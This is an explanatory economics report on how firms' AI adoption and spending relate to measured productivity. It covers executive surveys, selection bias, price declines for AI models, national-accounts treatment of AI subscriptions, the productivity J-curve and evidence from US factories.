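Executives expect more from the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4%, still less than half a percent a year, and reducing employment by 0.7%. American executives are more optimistic about productivity, expecting a 2.3% gain over the three years. About 3,000 American employees were also surveyed, and they expected a gain of only 0.9%. They thought AI would increase employment at their firms, while the executives thought AI would reduce it.

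The two surveys differ on how common gains are. At least a quarter of the CFOs reported a gain in 2025 alone, while 11% of executives in the other survey saw any effect in three years. This may be partly because the CFO survey covers only the US. Baslandze and colleagues also asked about output per worker alongside other possible benefits, such as faster decisions and happier customers, which may have encouraged positive answers.

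### Selection and reverse causation

Both surveys rely on managers to work out what AI changed. Researchers can instead compare firms that use a lot of AI with firms that use little, but these firms usually differ in other ways too.

Suppose a software startup raises $20 million, hires 30 people and buys AI tools for all of them. A year later it is much bigger than a rival that raised nothing, and it uses far more AI. A researcher who compared the two might credit the AI for the growth, although the money paid for both. This problem is called selection, and a related one is reverse causation, in which higher productivity leads to AI spending. For example, a retailer that has a record year may spend some of the profit on AI.

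In both examples, AI looks more useful than it is. It can also look less useful than it is if struggling firms turn to AI to cut costs. Researchers have several ways to reduce these problems, but none solves them completely.

| Design | What it deals with | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask managers what AI changed | Differences between firms, because nobody compares them | Managers must guess what would have happened without AI |
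| Compare a firm with itself over time | Lasting differences, such as a famous brand | Changes that arrive along with AI, such as new funding |
| Compare early adopters with later ones | Differences between firms that adopt and firms that never do | Whatever made a firm adopt when it did |
| Predict a firm's AI use from something outside the firm | The firm's own management, funding and luck | Outside conditions that affect productivity directly |

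Economists call the last of these an instrumental variable.

### Hiring at firms that spend heavily

Kharazian and colleagues compare early adopters of AI with later ones. They link Ramp's payment records to Revelio Labs' monthly estimates of employment at 21,559 American firms, which are based on online professional profiles. They count a firm as adopting AI when it begins to spend at least $100 a month on it for three months in a row.

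They divide adopters into heavy spenders, which averaged about $34 a month in AI spending per employee over those first three months, and light spenders, which averaged about $3. They then compare each heavy spender with firms that had not yet adopted AI but would later become heavy spenders, and do the same for light spenders.

Over the two years after adoption, headcount at heavy spenders was on average 10.2% higher than in the comparison group, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. Light spenders showed no significant change. The gap for heavy spenders widened from about 2% after three months to 21% after a year and 32% after 18 months.

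The choice of comparison group matters a great deal because heavy spenders were already growing faster than firms that never adopted. In the year before adoption, they had typically grown by 8.9%, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. Later adopters are a closer match, but not a perfect one. If their growth had been similar to that of heavy spenders, headcounts in the two groups should have moved together before adoption. They differed significantly in 3 of the 11 months tested, when chance alone would usually produce one at most.

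It is also hard to believe that AI alone produced this result. The average heavy spender had about 27 employees, so its early AI bill was roughly $900 a month. A 10.2% increase in headcount is 2.7 extra people, who would cost over $28,000 a month at the average salary in these firms. AI spending probably rose later, but it seems more likely that many of these firms were expanding anyway and bought AI as they grew. Only the information sector, which includes software and internet companies, shows a significant gain when analysed separately. Heavy spenders in that sector don't appear to have been growing unusually fast before they adopted AI, which makes the sector's result more credible than the overall one.

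Headcount also doesn't measure productivity. When a firm's workforce grows by 10%, sales per employee rise by about 4.5% if total sales grow by 15%, but fall by about 4.5% if total sales grow by only 5%. Kharazian and colleagues have no data on output, so they can't distinguish between these cases.

Other research contradicts the finding on junior jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that junior employment falls sharply at firms that adopt AI relative to firms that don't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that changes in employment at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged staff to use AI. The Ramp study is fairly good evidence that heavy AI spending and hiring can occur together, but it doesn't show that one causes the other.

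### AI specialists and organization capital

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026), a study from the University of Maryland, measures productivity directly and over a longer period, using 15 years of data on American public companies. It measures a firm's investment in AI by the share of its workers with AI skills, from machine learning to the latest agents.

Long (2026) reports in *Fact of the Week* that, between 2018 and 2024, firms whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker and 7.5 points more growth in total factor productivity. If growth in these shares followed a bell curve, a firm one standard deviation above the average would be ahead of about 84% of the others. This is roughly one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, which is large for a single technology.

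Babina and colleagues found no such link over the previous decade. An earlier study by Babina and others, which Castellacci includes in his review, found that firms investing in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mainly by creating new products. The two findings are compatible because a firm can grow without becoming more productive.

They attribute the recent gains to organization capital, which is lasting knowledge built into a firm's systems, data and ways of working. For example, a system that records how a firm's best lawyers negotiate and shares this with everyone could keep saving time for years, while using a model to draft one contract saves an hour once. Based on job descriptions, they classify 58% of AI jobs as helping to build this kind of knowledge, compared with 31% of other jobs, and find that these AI jobs drive the productivity gains. Babina adds that the gains build up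 over several years and are especially strong at firms that started with less organization capital.

The study follows firms over time and checks that earlier productivity trends, acquisitions, offshoring and pandemic shocks don't explain the result. But it can't rule out that a firm gained because it hired a better chief executive, who recruited AI specialists and fixed the warehouses in the same year. Like other counts of AI specialists, the measure captures little about everyday AI use.

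### European firms and their American peers

Of these studies, only *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, uses an instrumental variable. It matches the European Investment Bank's company survey to the accounts of more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the US.

They assigned each EU firm the AI adoption rate of similar American firms, rather than comparing European adopters directly with non-adopters. A Polish pump maker, for example, might get the rate for American machinery makers of about the same size. That rate reflects how useful AI tends to be in such a business, but doesn't depend on whether the Polish firm has good managers or easy access to credit. If EU firms assigned higher rates are more productive, AI is a likelier cause than the quality of the individual firm.

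They found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs. According to Castellacci's summary, large firms made most of the gains. The method would fail if the industries that adopted AI fastest in America were also becoming more productive in Europe for other reasons, such as a worldwide rise in demand for software.

Productivity rose in all three studies, but the explanations differ. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the whole gain to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker. Based on the American CFOs' answers, capital accounts for only 15% of the gain. In the Maryland study, TFP grew by more than sales per worker, which would normally mean that capital per worker had grown more slowly at firms that hired AI specialists.

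Differences in what they measure may explain some of this. The CFOs described a year of using mostly rented generative AI, whereas the European data begin in 2019, when a firm that adopted AI may have been more likely to buy machinery or servers along with it. Output that comes from extra capital has to pay for that capital, while a gain in TFP is closer to getting more output for the same money.

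### Evidence from whole industries

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has looked for AI's effects in industry data. Its paper *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, first checks whether firms can predict their own use of AI. It compares the share of businesses that told the Census Bureau they would be using AI in six months with the share that later said they were, and reports an average error of two percentage points or less.

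According to TechInformed, businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by only 14%. Adoption then exceeded expectations before the two converged.

Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. Industries where firms mainly wanted to expand their range of goods or services had faster growth in both TFP and labour productivity. Where firms wanted to automate tasks, labour's contribution to output growth didn't fall significantly. The first result fits the CFO survey's finding about new products but supports it only weakly, because an industry average mixes the few firms that used AI at the time with the many that didn't.

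Another BEA paper, *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, comes closer to comparing breadth with intensity. It divided the economy into combinations of state and industry, such as finance in Ohio. Real output had grown faster since 2020 where more workers said they used AI frequently. The Census Bureau's adoption rate for each industry showed no such pattern.

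The dates weaken this apparent support for measures of intensity. The data on AI use come from 2025 and 2026, while the output data end in 2024. Heavy AI use in 2025 can't have caused growth in 2022, so either those places already used more AI or growing businesses later took it up. The Census rate also varies only by industry, not by state, so it is less likely to match local growth. Makridis and colleagues call their estimates descriptive rather than causal.

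### The national figures and the S&P 500

If AI were making many firms much more productive, national statistics should eventually show it. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board reviewed the evidence in mid-2026 and concluded that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large effects are likely in future.

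Some firms can make real gains from AI even if the national effect is small. If every adopter became 4% more productive, as in the European study, and adopters employed 32% of workers, as in the Census Bureau's survey, productivity across the economy would rise by about 1.3%. Spread over five years, that is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which other changes in the economy could easily hide.

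The CFO survey is harder to reconcile with the Fed's review. Even when weighted to represent the whole economy, it implies a gain of 0.6% for 2025, which would add substantially to one year's growth. The four-country survey fits the review much better, with a gain of 0.29% over three years, or about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

Competition could explain part of the difference. If a travel agency uses AI to win customers from a rival, its executive reports extra revenue from AI. The rival's executive is unlikely to attribute the lost revenue to the rival's own use of AI, so the survey would record a gain even though the two agencies together sold no more holidays than before. The gains CFOs reported from reaching customers seem especially prone to this problem.

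Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, is more sceptical. In October 2026 he compared the seven technology giants in the S&P 500 with the other 493 companies. Revenue per employee and profit margins had risen at the seven and stayed flat at the rest, according to EconoTimes' *Slok Says AI Token Costs Are Pressuring Margins at Some U.S. Companies*. Earlier figures in Fortune (2026) show the seven companies' margins rising from around 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while the others' stayed around 10%.

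The comparison shows that AI hasn't transformed the profits of large American companies in general, but it is weaker evidence on whether heavy users gain. The seven giants include companies that sell AI chips and computing power, so their margins partly reflect what other firms spend on AI. The other 493 include both heavy users and firms that hardly use AI. If a fifth of them had raised their margins by two percentage points thanks to AI, the average would have risen by only 0.4 points.

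Margins also move for many other reasons. In *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, Slok (2026) notes that health care companies' margins have halved since 2015, a decline that began long before they could have spent much on generative AI. And if competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers, productivity can rise while margins stay the same.

### Some AI or more AI

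Much of this evidence compares firms that use AI with firms that don't, so it covers adoption rather than intensity. The CFO survey allows both comparisons. Firms that invested in AI in 2025 had implied gains one percentage point higher than firms that did not. Among the firms that invested, those that spent more did not have significantly higher implied gains.

For 2026, executives who plan to spend more on AI do expect larger gains. A firm that spends ten times as much as another expects about 0.9 points more productivity growth. But an executive who has just approved a large AI budget is likely to expect a lot from it. Baslandze and colleagues also use total spending without adjusting for firm size, so a budget of $300,000 counts the same in a firm of 50 people as in one of 5,000. Comparing spending per employee could give a different answer.

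Studies of deeper use are also mixed. In the Census supplement, firms with deeper AI use reported better commercial performance, while Yu and colleagues found no significant link between their scores and revenue per employee. The strongest evidence that firms gain more by using more AI is the Maryland study, in which productivity growth rose with the share of AI specialists. Since the gains came from specialists who build lasting knowledge into the firm, the result is better evidence for integrating AI than for using more of it.

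The evidence supports a gain from adopting AI, probably of a few percent at most for a typical adopter so far. It doesn't yet show that a firm gains by buying more tokens or sending more messages, because none of these studies compares a firm's tokens or messages per employee with its own later output per worker. AI providers and their customers hold the records needed for this comparison.

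## Why AI spending and productivity differ in the accounts

A firm's AI bill might be a poor guide to how much AI adds to its output, even if records are complete and every firm uses AI sensibly. AI prices change fast, and both company accounts and national statistics record some of AI's benefits in the wrong place or leave them out.

### A flat budget buys more each year

Spending equals price times quantity, so it tracks use well only when prices are steady. The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost at which any model can reach a given score on five benchmark tests in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to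 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

At that rate, a firm that kept spending $1,000 a month on AI could buy 13 times as much work of the same standard a year later. If it bought only as much work as before, it would spend $77 a month. A researcher who measured adoption by spending would see no change in the first case and a 92% decline in the second.

Many firms use the savings from falling prices to buy better models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly flat during 2025. Yet the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, had fallen 1,000-fold in two years. Customers had switched to more capable models. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on a capability index at the start of the year and 0.44 at the end. New versions often launch at their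 predecessor's price, so a customer who upgrades gets a better model for the same money.

A better model can also make each task more expensive by using more tokens. Suppose an insurer's model reads each claim once, using 5,000 tokens at $2 per million, or one cent. A newer model at the same price per token also checks the policy and the photographs, using 100,000 tokens, or 20 cents. The bill for the same 10,000 claims a month rises from $100 to $2,000. The upgrade could still save the insurer money if it catches one false claim for $5,000. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

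Two firms can also pay very different prices for similar AI. Demirer and colleagues found that prices for models with the same capability score varied up to 100-fold, and that open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Some of the extra money may buy speed or reliability that the score doesn't capture. But a firm that spends ten times as much on AI as another may not be using ten times as much of it.

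The effect of a price cut on spending depends on the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of one, a 10% price cut raises use by about 10% and leaves spending roughly unchanged. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity just above one, using daily price differences between providers of the same model. Part of that response comes from customers switching providers, so total use probably responds less, and a price cut might at first reduce total spending. Over time, new uses and customers can outweigh this, as in Bain's figures, where spending rose although tokens became cheaper.

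### Which price index to use

To work out how much more AI a firm has bought, a researcher has to adjust its spending for price changes. The table shows what it would mean for spending to double in one year under three measures of price.

| Measure of price | Annual fall | Increase in AI bought |
|---|---|---|
| List prices of models already on sale | 7% | 2.1-fold |
| List prices per token, adjusted for capability | 40% | 3.3-fold |
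| Lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score | 92% | 26-fold |

The first two rows come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which covers January 2025 to July 2026. The first index follows each model's price from month to month. It misses most of the improvement because the gains come from new models priced close to the ones they surpass. The second index estimates how price varies with capability across all the models on sale, and how that relationship changes over time. The 40% fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%, and half of it came in two months.

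Epoch's figure in the third row is much larger, partly because it tracks only the cheapest way to reach a given score. It also measures the cost of answering a question, while Zhu measures the price per token. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't establish that it fell. This result doesn't contradict Epoch's, because Zhu's per-task data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest.

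A firm that keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model would be closer to the third row, and one that stays with a familiar supplier may be closer to the second. Neither index measures the cost of ordinary office work. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. An office task may also need a person to check the answer, and that person's wage won't fall 13-fold in a year.

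### When AI is 0.1% of costs

For many firms, AI is a tiny part of total costs, and economic theory then predicts a tiny effect from buying a little more. Consider a firm that keeps its costs as low as possible and can't influence the prices it pays. If an extra dollar of AI added more output than an extra dollar of wages, the firm would move money from wages to AI until the two were equal. An extra dollar therefore adds the same output whichever input the firm spends it on. If doubling every input would also double output, this leads to the cost-share rule:

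percentage change in output ≈ AI's share of costs × percentage change in AI use

Suppose a firm spends $10 million a month, including $10,000, or 0.1%, on AI. Using 1% more AI would raise its output by about 0.001%. Doubling its use would raise output by a little less than 0.1%, because extra AI normally becomes less useful as a firm buys more. If AI's share of costs stayed at 0.1% throughout, output would rise by 2^0.001 − 1, or about 0.07%.

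An effect that small would be almost impossible to find in company accounts, since sales often move by several percent a year for other reasons. Among firms in the CFO survey that invested in AI, those that spent more did not report significantly larger implied gains. We should expect that result for firms with small AI budgets even if they spend every dollar well. The rule gives much larger effects for firms like Ramp's top 1%, which can spend about as much on AI as on payroll.

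The rule also helps in judging large claims. If executives at the $10 million firm credit AI with a 2% rise in output, worth about $200,000 a month, they are claiming that $10,000 of AI returned 20 times its cost. That is possible, but other changes at the firm may well explain part of the rise.

### Why the rule fails for large changes

The cost-share rule can badly understate the gain from a large fall in prices. Suppose the firm spends its $10,000 a month on AI that checks 10,000 documents at $1 each, and the price then drops to 10 cents. At that price, the firm finds it worth checking 60,000 documents, so its monthly bill falls to $6,000.

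The firm saves 90 cents on each of the first 10,000 documents, or $9,000. The other 50,000 are worth checking now that the price has fallen from $1 to 10 cents. If the value of a check falls evenly from $1 for the first of these to 10 cents for the last, the average is 55 cents. After paying 10 cents, the firm gains 45 cents on each, or $22,500. Its total gain is $31,500 a month, although its AI spending has fallen by 40%.

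This gain is the area under the firm's demand curve between the old price and the new one. The curve shows how much AI the firm would buy at each price. Under the cost-share rule, the gain would be the original 0.1% share times the 90% price cut, which is 0.09% of costs, or $9,000. That figure leaves out the gain from the 50,000 documents that the firm didn't check before.

The problem remains if we start from the change in use instead of the change in price. The 50,000 extra checks are worth $27,500 to the firm before subtracting what it pays for them, but they would be valued at $5,000 using the new price and $50,000 using the old one. For a firm that has never used AI, the rule gives no answer because a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

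The rule also assumes that the firm has already adjusted to current prices. With prices falling this fast, a budget that was right in January may be far too small by December, and an extra dollar spent on AI could then be worth several dollars. Training staff and reorganising work can delay the adjustment further.

With flat-rate subscriptions, the rule may instead overestimate how much output a firm gains from doubling the number of messages. Once the firm has paid for an employee's subscription, another message usually costs nothing, so the employee can sensibly send messages that are worth very little.

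Economists use the same idea to divide a whole economy's growth among its inputs, weighting each input by its share of costs or income. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) uses a related framework and attributes half of American labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024, or about one percentage point a year, to software products and software research. It concludes that AI is already affecting official productivity figures. But software includes far more than AI, and most of the period came before the release of ChatGPT, so the result is compatible with the Federal Reserve economists' view that generative AI has had only a small effect so far.

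### Subscriptions and software assets

Measured productivity also depends on how a firm pays for AI. National accounts treat software that a firm buys outright, commissions or writes for itself as an asset, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes AI as software at its core. A subscription, however, usually counts as a running cost. A draft chapter of the United Nations manual for national accounts describes cloud services as mainly intermediate consumption, meaning things that firms use up in production. The IMF's *Measurement of Cloud Computing in National Accounts* includes software sold as an online service in this category.

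Suppose a firm has 50 employees, sales of $10 million and $4 million of purchases from other firms. Its value added is $6 million, or $120,000 per employee. If it buys $1 million of AI software as an asset, its value added stays the same. If it spends $1 million on subscriptions instead, its value added falls to $5 million, or $100,000 per employee, unless the AI brings in more sales or cuts other purchases. Revenue per employee is $200,000 either way. The country's total output needn't fall if the AI provider is domestic, because the provider gains the $1 million in sales.

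Treating AI subscriptions as running costs is reasonable when a firm uses tokens to answer today's customers. But programmers may use the same subscription to write a billing system that lasts five years. Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that firms also build datasets, prompt libraries and testing systems around AI, and that current rules treat most of this spending as a running cost. As a result, measured productivity tends to be too low while the firm builds these things and too high when it later benefits from them. Unrecorded spending on reorganising work has a similar effect.

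According to Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), American accounting rules have no standard specifically for AI, so finance departments apply older guidance on software and research. A firm that records development work as an asset spreads the cost over several years. At first, it will report higher profits than a firm that records the work as an expense and takes the whole cost at once, even if their AI systems are identical.

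### Free and bundled AI

Spending data leave out free chatbots, but a firm whose staff use them may still produce more per worker, and that gain would appear in its total factor productivity (TFP). A study relating productivity to spending would record higher productivity with no AI spending at this firm, making AI spending look less useful than it is.

Statisticians can also mistake the addition of AI features to ordinary software for inflation. Suppose the price of an office suite rises from $30 to $36 per user when the supplier adds an AI assistant. If the assistant is worth the extra $6, the supplier's real output has risen. But if statisticians record the whole price rise as 20% inflation, real output appears unchanged. Carollo and colleagues report that American software prices have risen and that AI features may be part of the reason. Zhu notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics'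 consumer price index compares the same software products over time without a statistical adjustment for quality, which makes the index prone to counting such improvements as inflation.

Brookings describes the opposite case, in which a supplier adds AI features and keeps its price the same. Real output should then rise, but it stays flat in the accounts if the price index doesn't capture the improvement.

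These errors largely cancel in GDP for subscriptions that businesses buy, because the software company's missing output is also a missing input for its customers. The company looks less productive than it is, and its customers look more productive than they are. The errors don't cancel for software that households buy or that firms record as an asset, so measured real GDP is too low. Poor software price data may therefore distort estimates of which industries gain from AI more than estimates of the total gain from business subscriptions.

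### Gains that go to customers

A law firm might use AI to answer clients in a day instead of a week and charge the same fee. Its clients are better off, but its revenue per employee doesn't change unless faster service brings in more work. National statistics usually won't reflect the improvement either, because that would require a price index for legal services that adjusts for speed.

Economists have long disagreed about how much output goes unmeasured in this way. In 2017 Chad Syverson argued that unmeasured quality improvements would have to be implausibly large to explain America's productivity slowdown. Brookings replies that his calculation concentrated on a few computer-related industries, whereas AI is changing many others. That is a fair reason to repeat the calculation, but it doesn't show that the unmeasured gains are large. The problem is clearer for individual firms, because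 even a small unmeasured improvement could matter when measured gains are only 1% or 2%.

Customers can also gain through lower prices. Suppose an accounting firm with 100 employees prepares 20,000 tax returns a year at $1,000 each. With AI, the same staff can prepare 22,000. Its competitors use AI too, and competition drives the price down to about $909.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns per employee | 200 | 220 |
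| Price per return | $1,000 | $909 |
| Revenue per employee | $200,000 | $200,000 |

If labour productivity at tax preparation firms rises by 10% but competition pushes down their prices, revenue per employee may not change. A statistical agency could still detect the gain by dividing revenue by an accurate price index for tax returns. A study that compares company accounts usually can't, because few firms publish their own prices. This is one reason to be cautious about Yu and colleagues' finding that AI had no significant link with revenue per employee. Such price competition is most likely in industries where nearly every firm has adopted AI, so the measured gain could be smallest where adoption is highest.

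### Sales taken from rivals

Like the CFOs' answers, company accounts can exaggerate the productivity gain from AI when a firm wins sales from a rival. Suppose two accounting firms each have 100 employees and $20 million in revenue. One uses AI to target its advertising and wins $2 million of business from the other, while both keep the same number of staff. Revenue per employee rises to $220,000 at the first firm and falls to $180,000 at the second. The AI user's revenue per employee is now 22% higher than its rival's, although the two firms together prepare no more tax returns than before.

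When a firm that adopts AI takes sales from a rival that doesn't, comparing the two counts the transfer twice, once as the adopter's gain and once as the rival's loss. This error can affect any study that compares adopters with non-adopters in the same market. Researchers could reduce it by measuring total output across the market or by checking whether rivals lose sales when a firm adopts AI.

If the second firm then buys the same advertising tool and wins its clients back, revenue at both firms returns to $20 million, but both now pay for AI. Neither can safely cancel, because it would lose clients to the other. Each firm is spending sensibly, but the spending hasn't raised their combined output.

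### Which way the errors run

AI spending and revenue per employee are both flawed measures of the real gain from AI, but for different reasons. The table compares each with that gain, assuming nothing else changes.

| | AI spending | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets cheaper and the budget stays flat | Understates the gain | Captures the gain if sales rise |
| One firm pays more than another for the same AI | Overstates its gain | Not affected |
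| AI is free or bundled at no extra charge | Understates the gain | Captures the gain if sales rise |
| AI improves quality but the price stays the same | Doesn't show the gain | Understates the gain |
| Firms pass savings on to customers | Doesn't show the gain | Understates the gain |
| A firm takes sales from its rivals | Overstates the gain to the economy | Overstates the gain to the economy |

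Booking AI as a running cost instead of an asset mainly changes the years in which the spending reduces a firm's profit and value added. The amount the firm spends stays the same.

Falling prices probably cause the largest of these errors over time, so growth in spending likely understates growth in what firms get from AI. When firms are compared in the same month, the bigger spender can look better than it is because firms pay different prices and some win sales from rivals. Researchers relating AI spending to productivity would therefore benefit from recording which models each firm buys and, where possible, measuring output by the number of tax returns prepared or claims settled.

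## Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

An insurer that wants to use AI to pay simple claims on the day they arrive has to buy a model, but its staff also have to clean up old claims records, decide which claims the model may pay, and learn a different job. Many economists think AI spending pays off only alongside complementary investments like these. On this view, the complementary investments are larger and slower than the spending on AI itself, and they hardly appear in the accounts because much of their cost is the time of people already on the payroll.

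In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) model how this unrecorded work affects productivity statistics. They note that factories took a generation to find layouts that made full use of electric motors. For computers, they draw on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, in which each dollar of computers was associated with about $12 of a firm's stock market value. If the computers are worth $1, investors must be paying the other $11 for things missing from the balance sheet, such as trained staff and better processes.

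The $12 estimate has a margin of error of about $8 either way. It is also only valid if investors value firms correctly. During a stock market bubble, this method would count some of the excess in share prices as hidden assets.

### How hidden investment bends the figures

While a firm builds hidden assets, it uses labour and capital to make something that isn't counted as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later, those assets help produce services that do count as output, but the assets aren't counted as an input, so measured productivity is too high.

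Suppose the insurer has 100 employees, who each produce $100,000 of services a year with equipment that never changes. Over three years it moves some of them to building the new claims system. Every dollar of their work adds 30 cents of services a year, starting the following year, and the system doesn't wear out.

| Year | Staff building the system | Recorded output | Unrecorded assets built | Total output | Measured productivity (year 1 = 100) |
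|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10.00m | $0 | $10.00m | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | $9.00m | $1.00m | $10.00m | 90 |
| 3 | 10 | $9.30m | $1.00m | $10.30m | 93 |
| 4 | 5 | $10.10m | $0.50m | $10.60m | 101 |
| 5 | 0 | $10.75m | $0 | $10.75m | 107.5 |
| 6 | 0 | $10.75m | $0 | $10.75m | 107.5 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then climbs to 7.5% above its starting level. True TFP, which counts the system both as output and as an input, never changes, because each employee and each dollar of the system produce as much in year 6 as at the start. The project is still a good investment. It costs $2.5 million of staff time and brings in $750,000 a year, although the insurer's cumulative recorded output stays below what it would have been without the project until year 7.

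Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a general formula for this error. Let η be the share of total output that consists of newly built hidden assets, and s the share of total output that existing hidden assets earn. Total output then grows by a weighted average of growth in recorded output and growth in hidden investment. Subtracting the contributions of labour, ordinary capital and hidden assets gives:

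true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × growth in hidden investment − s × growth in hidden assets

Rearranging gives the error:

measured − true TFP growth = η × (measured TFP growth − growth in hidden investment) + s × growth in hidden assets

Early on, hidden investment grows fast and the firm has few hidden assets, so the first term usually dominates and the error is negative. Suppose hidden investment is 2% of total output and grows by 50% a year. Hidden assets also grow by 50% but earn only 0.8% of output. If measured TFP growth is 1%, the error in percentage points is:

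0.02 × (1 − 50) + 0.008 × 50 = −0.58

True growth is therefore about 1.6%. Some years later, hidden investment is 5% of output and grows by only 5% a year, while the assets earn 5% of output and still grow by 15%. If measured growth is again 1%, the error becomes:

0.05 × (1 − 5) + 0.05 × 15 = +0.55

True growth is now only 0.45%. The formula does not require the errors to occur in this order. If hidden investment grew slowly from the start, the second term could be larger throughout, and measured productivity growth would never be too low.

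### Software, research and the slowdown after 2004

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data, assuming $10 of market value for every dollar of computer hardware or software. They estimate that true total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017, mostly because of software. The adjustment is smaller if they assume less market value per dollar.

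They found no J-curve for research and development (R&D). Each dollar of R&D also came with at least a dollar of hidden assets, but firms had invested in R&D at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the two errors nearly cancelled out.

The model also does not explain the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004. On official figures, average TFP growth was 1.23 percentage points a year lower in 2005–2017 than in 1995–2004. Adjusting for hidden investment raises the level of productivity, but it widens the gap in growth to 1.49 points because it adds more to growth in the earlier period than in the later one.

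The researchers calculated that hidden investment related to AI could account for the shortfall in GDP growth in 2017 if it amounted to $2.70 to $4.10 for every dollar that companies were recorded as investing in AI. They thought this plausible given the figures for computers. But AI spending had been much smaller a few years before, so they doubted that it explained much of the earlier shortfall.

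### AI in American factories

In the insurer example, the dip is entirely an accounting effect. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies manufacturing firms and concludes that many also lost real output. For instance, a production line that learns by experiment has to try settings that turn out to be worse than the old ones. A factory may also keep its old line running as a backup until managers trust the new one.

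In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with the Census Bureau on two surveys. The first measured AI use in 2017 at about 55,000 manufacturing firms, which they linked to production data for 2012 and 2017 and to later growth up to 2021. The second, which was compulsory, covered AI use at about 28,500 plants in 2021. They report that 22.8% of plants used any AI that year.

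The plants used systems such as machine vision, speech recognition and AI-enabled robots for jobs like quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. None of this was the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. The researchers combined the answers into an index of how much AI each business used. The table shows the results for a business one standard deviation higher on the index.

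| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, adjusted for size, industry, management and capital | TFP 1.3% lower |
| Plants in 2021, using an instrumental variable | TFP 44% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Productivity 1.9% lower |
| Growth of surviving firms, 2017–2021 | Employment +0.8%, sales +0.5%, sales per worker +0.3% |

The comparison between 2012 and 2017 assumes that practically no firm used AI in 2012, and it can't separate AI from other changes in those years.

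### Where the 44% comes from

McElheran and colleagues based their instrumental variable on plant managers' answers to a question about barriers to AI. They treated a plant as having no gap in AI expertise if its manager did not name one as a barrier.

Plants without the gap scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their labour productivity was about 6% lower (0.064 in logarithms). The method attributes the whole productivity difference to AI:

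−0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77

Converted from logarithms, that estimate means a plant one standard deviation higher on the index produces 54% less output per worker and has 44% lower TFP. The estimated loss in profit is about $11 million per plant, as much as the average plant earned. An April 2025 draft by McElheran and colleagues put the productivity loss at around 60 percentage points. That may be much the same estimate before conversion, because the later TFP figure is −0.587 in logarithms.

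The estimated 44% loss applies to the roughly 3% of plants that used more AI only because they had the expertise, and the researchers don't think a typical adopter lost that much. These plants were less digitised than average and probably had poorer data for training AI systems. Plants that expected large gains would have adopted AI anyway, so they don't affect the estimate.

Even for that small group, the 44% looks fragile, because dividing by 0.083 multiplies any error in the productivity gap by twelve. If half of the 6% gap were unrelated to AI, the estimated loss of output per worker would fall from 54% to about 32%.

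The plants that reported a lack of expertise may be more productive partly because their managers are more capable. Only 12% of managers named a lack of expertise, so the other 88% must include some who had never thought seriously about AI. A capable manager who had looked into AI might be more likely to notice which skills were missing.

McElheran and colleagues tested for this kind of problem in two groups where the answer didn't predict AI use: workshops that make small custom batches, and firms with a single plant. As they had hoped, the answer had no significant link with productivity in either group. But both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the one in the full sample. The losses of 1–2% are therefore a better guide to what an ordinary adopter experienced.

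### Older plants and younger firms

The large losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, where the instrumental-variable estimate is a TFP loss of about 68%. Younger plants show no significant loss. The researchers attribute roughly half of the older plants' loss to a decline in management practices that had worked before, such as having shop-floor staff review performance figures. The April draft attributed only a third of the loss to this decline.

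Other results also suggest disruption on the factory floor. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets lost less than others, as did plants that made a few products in a continuous flow.

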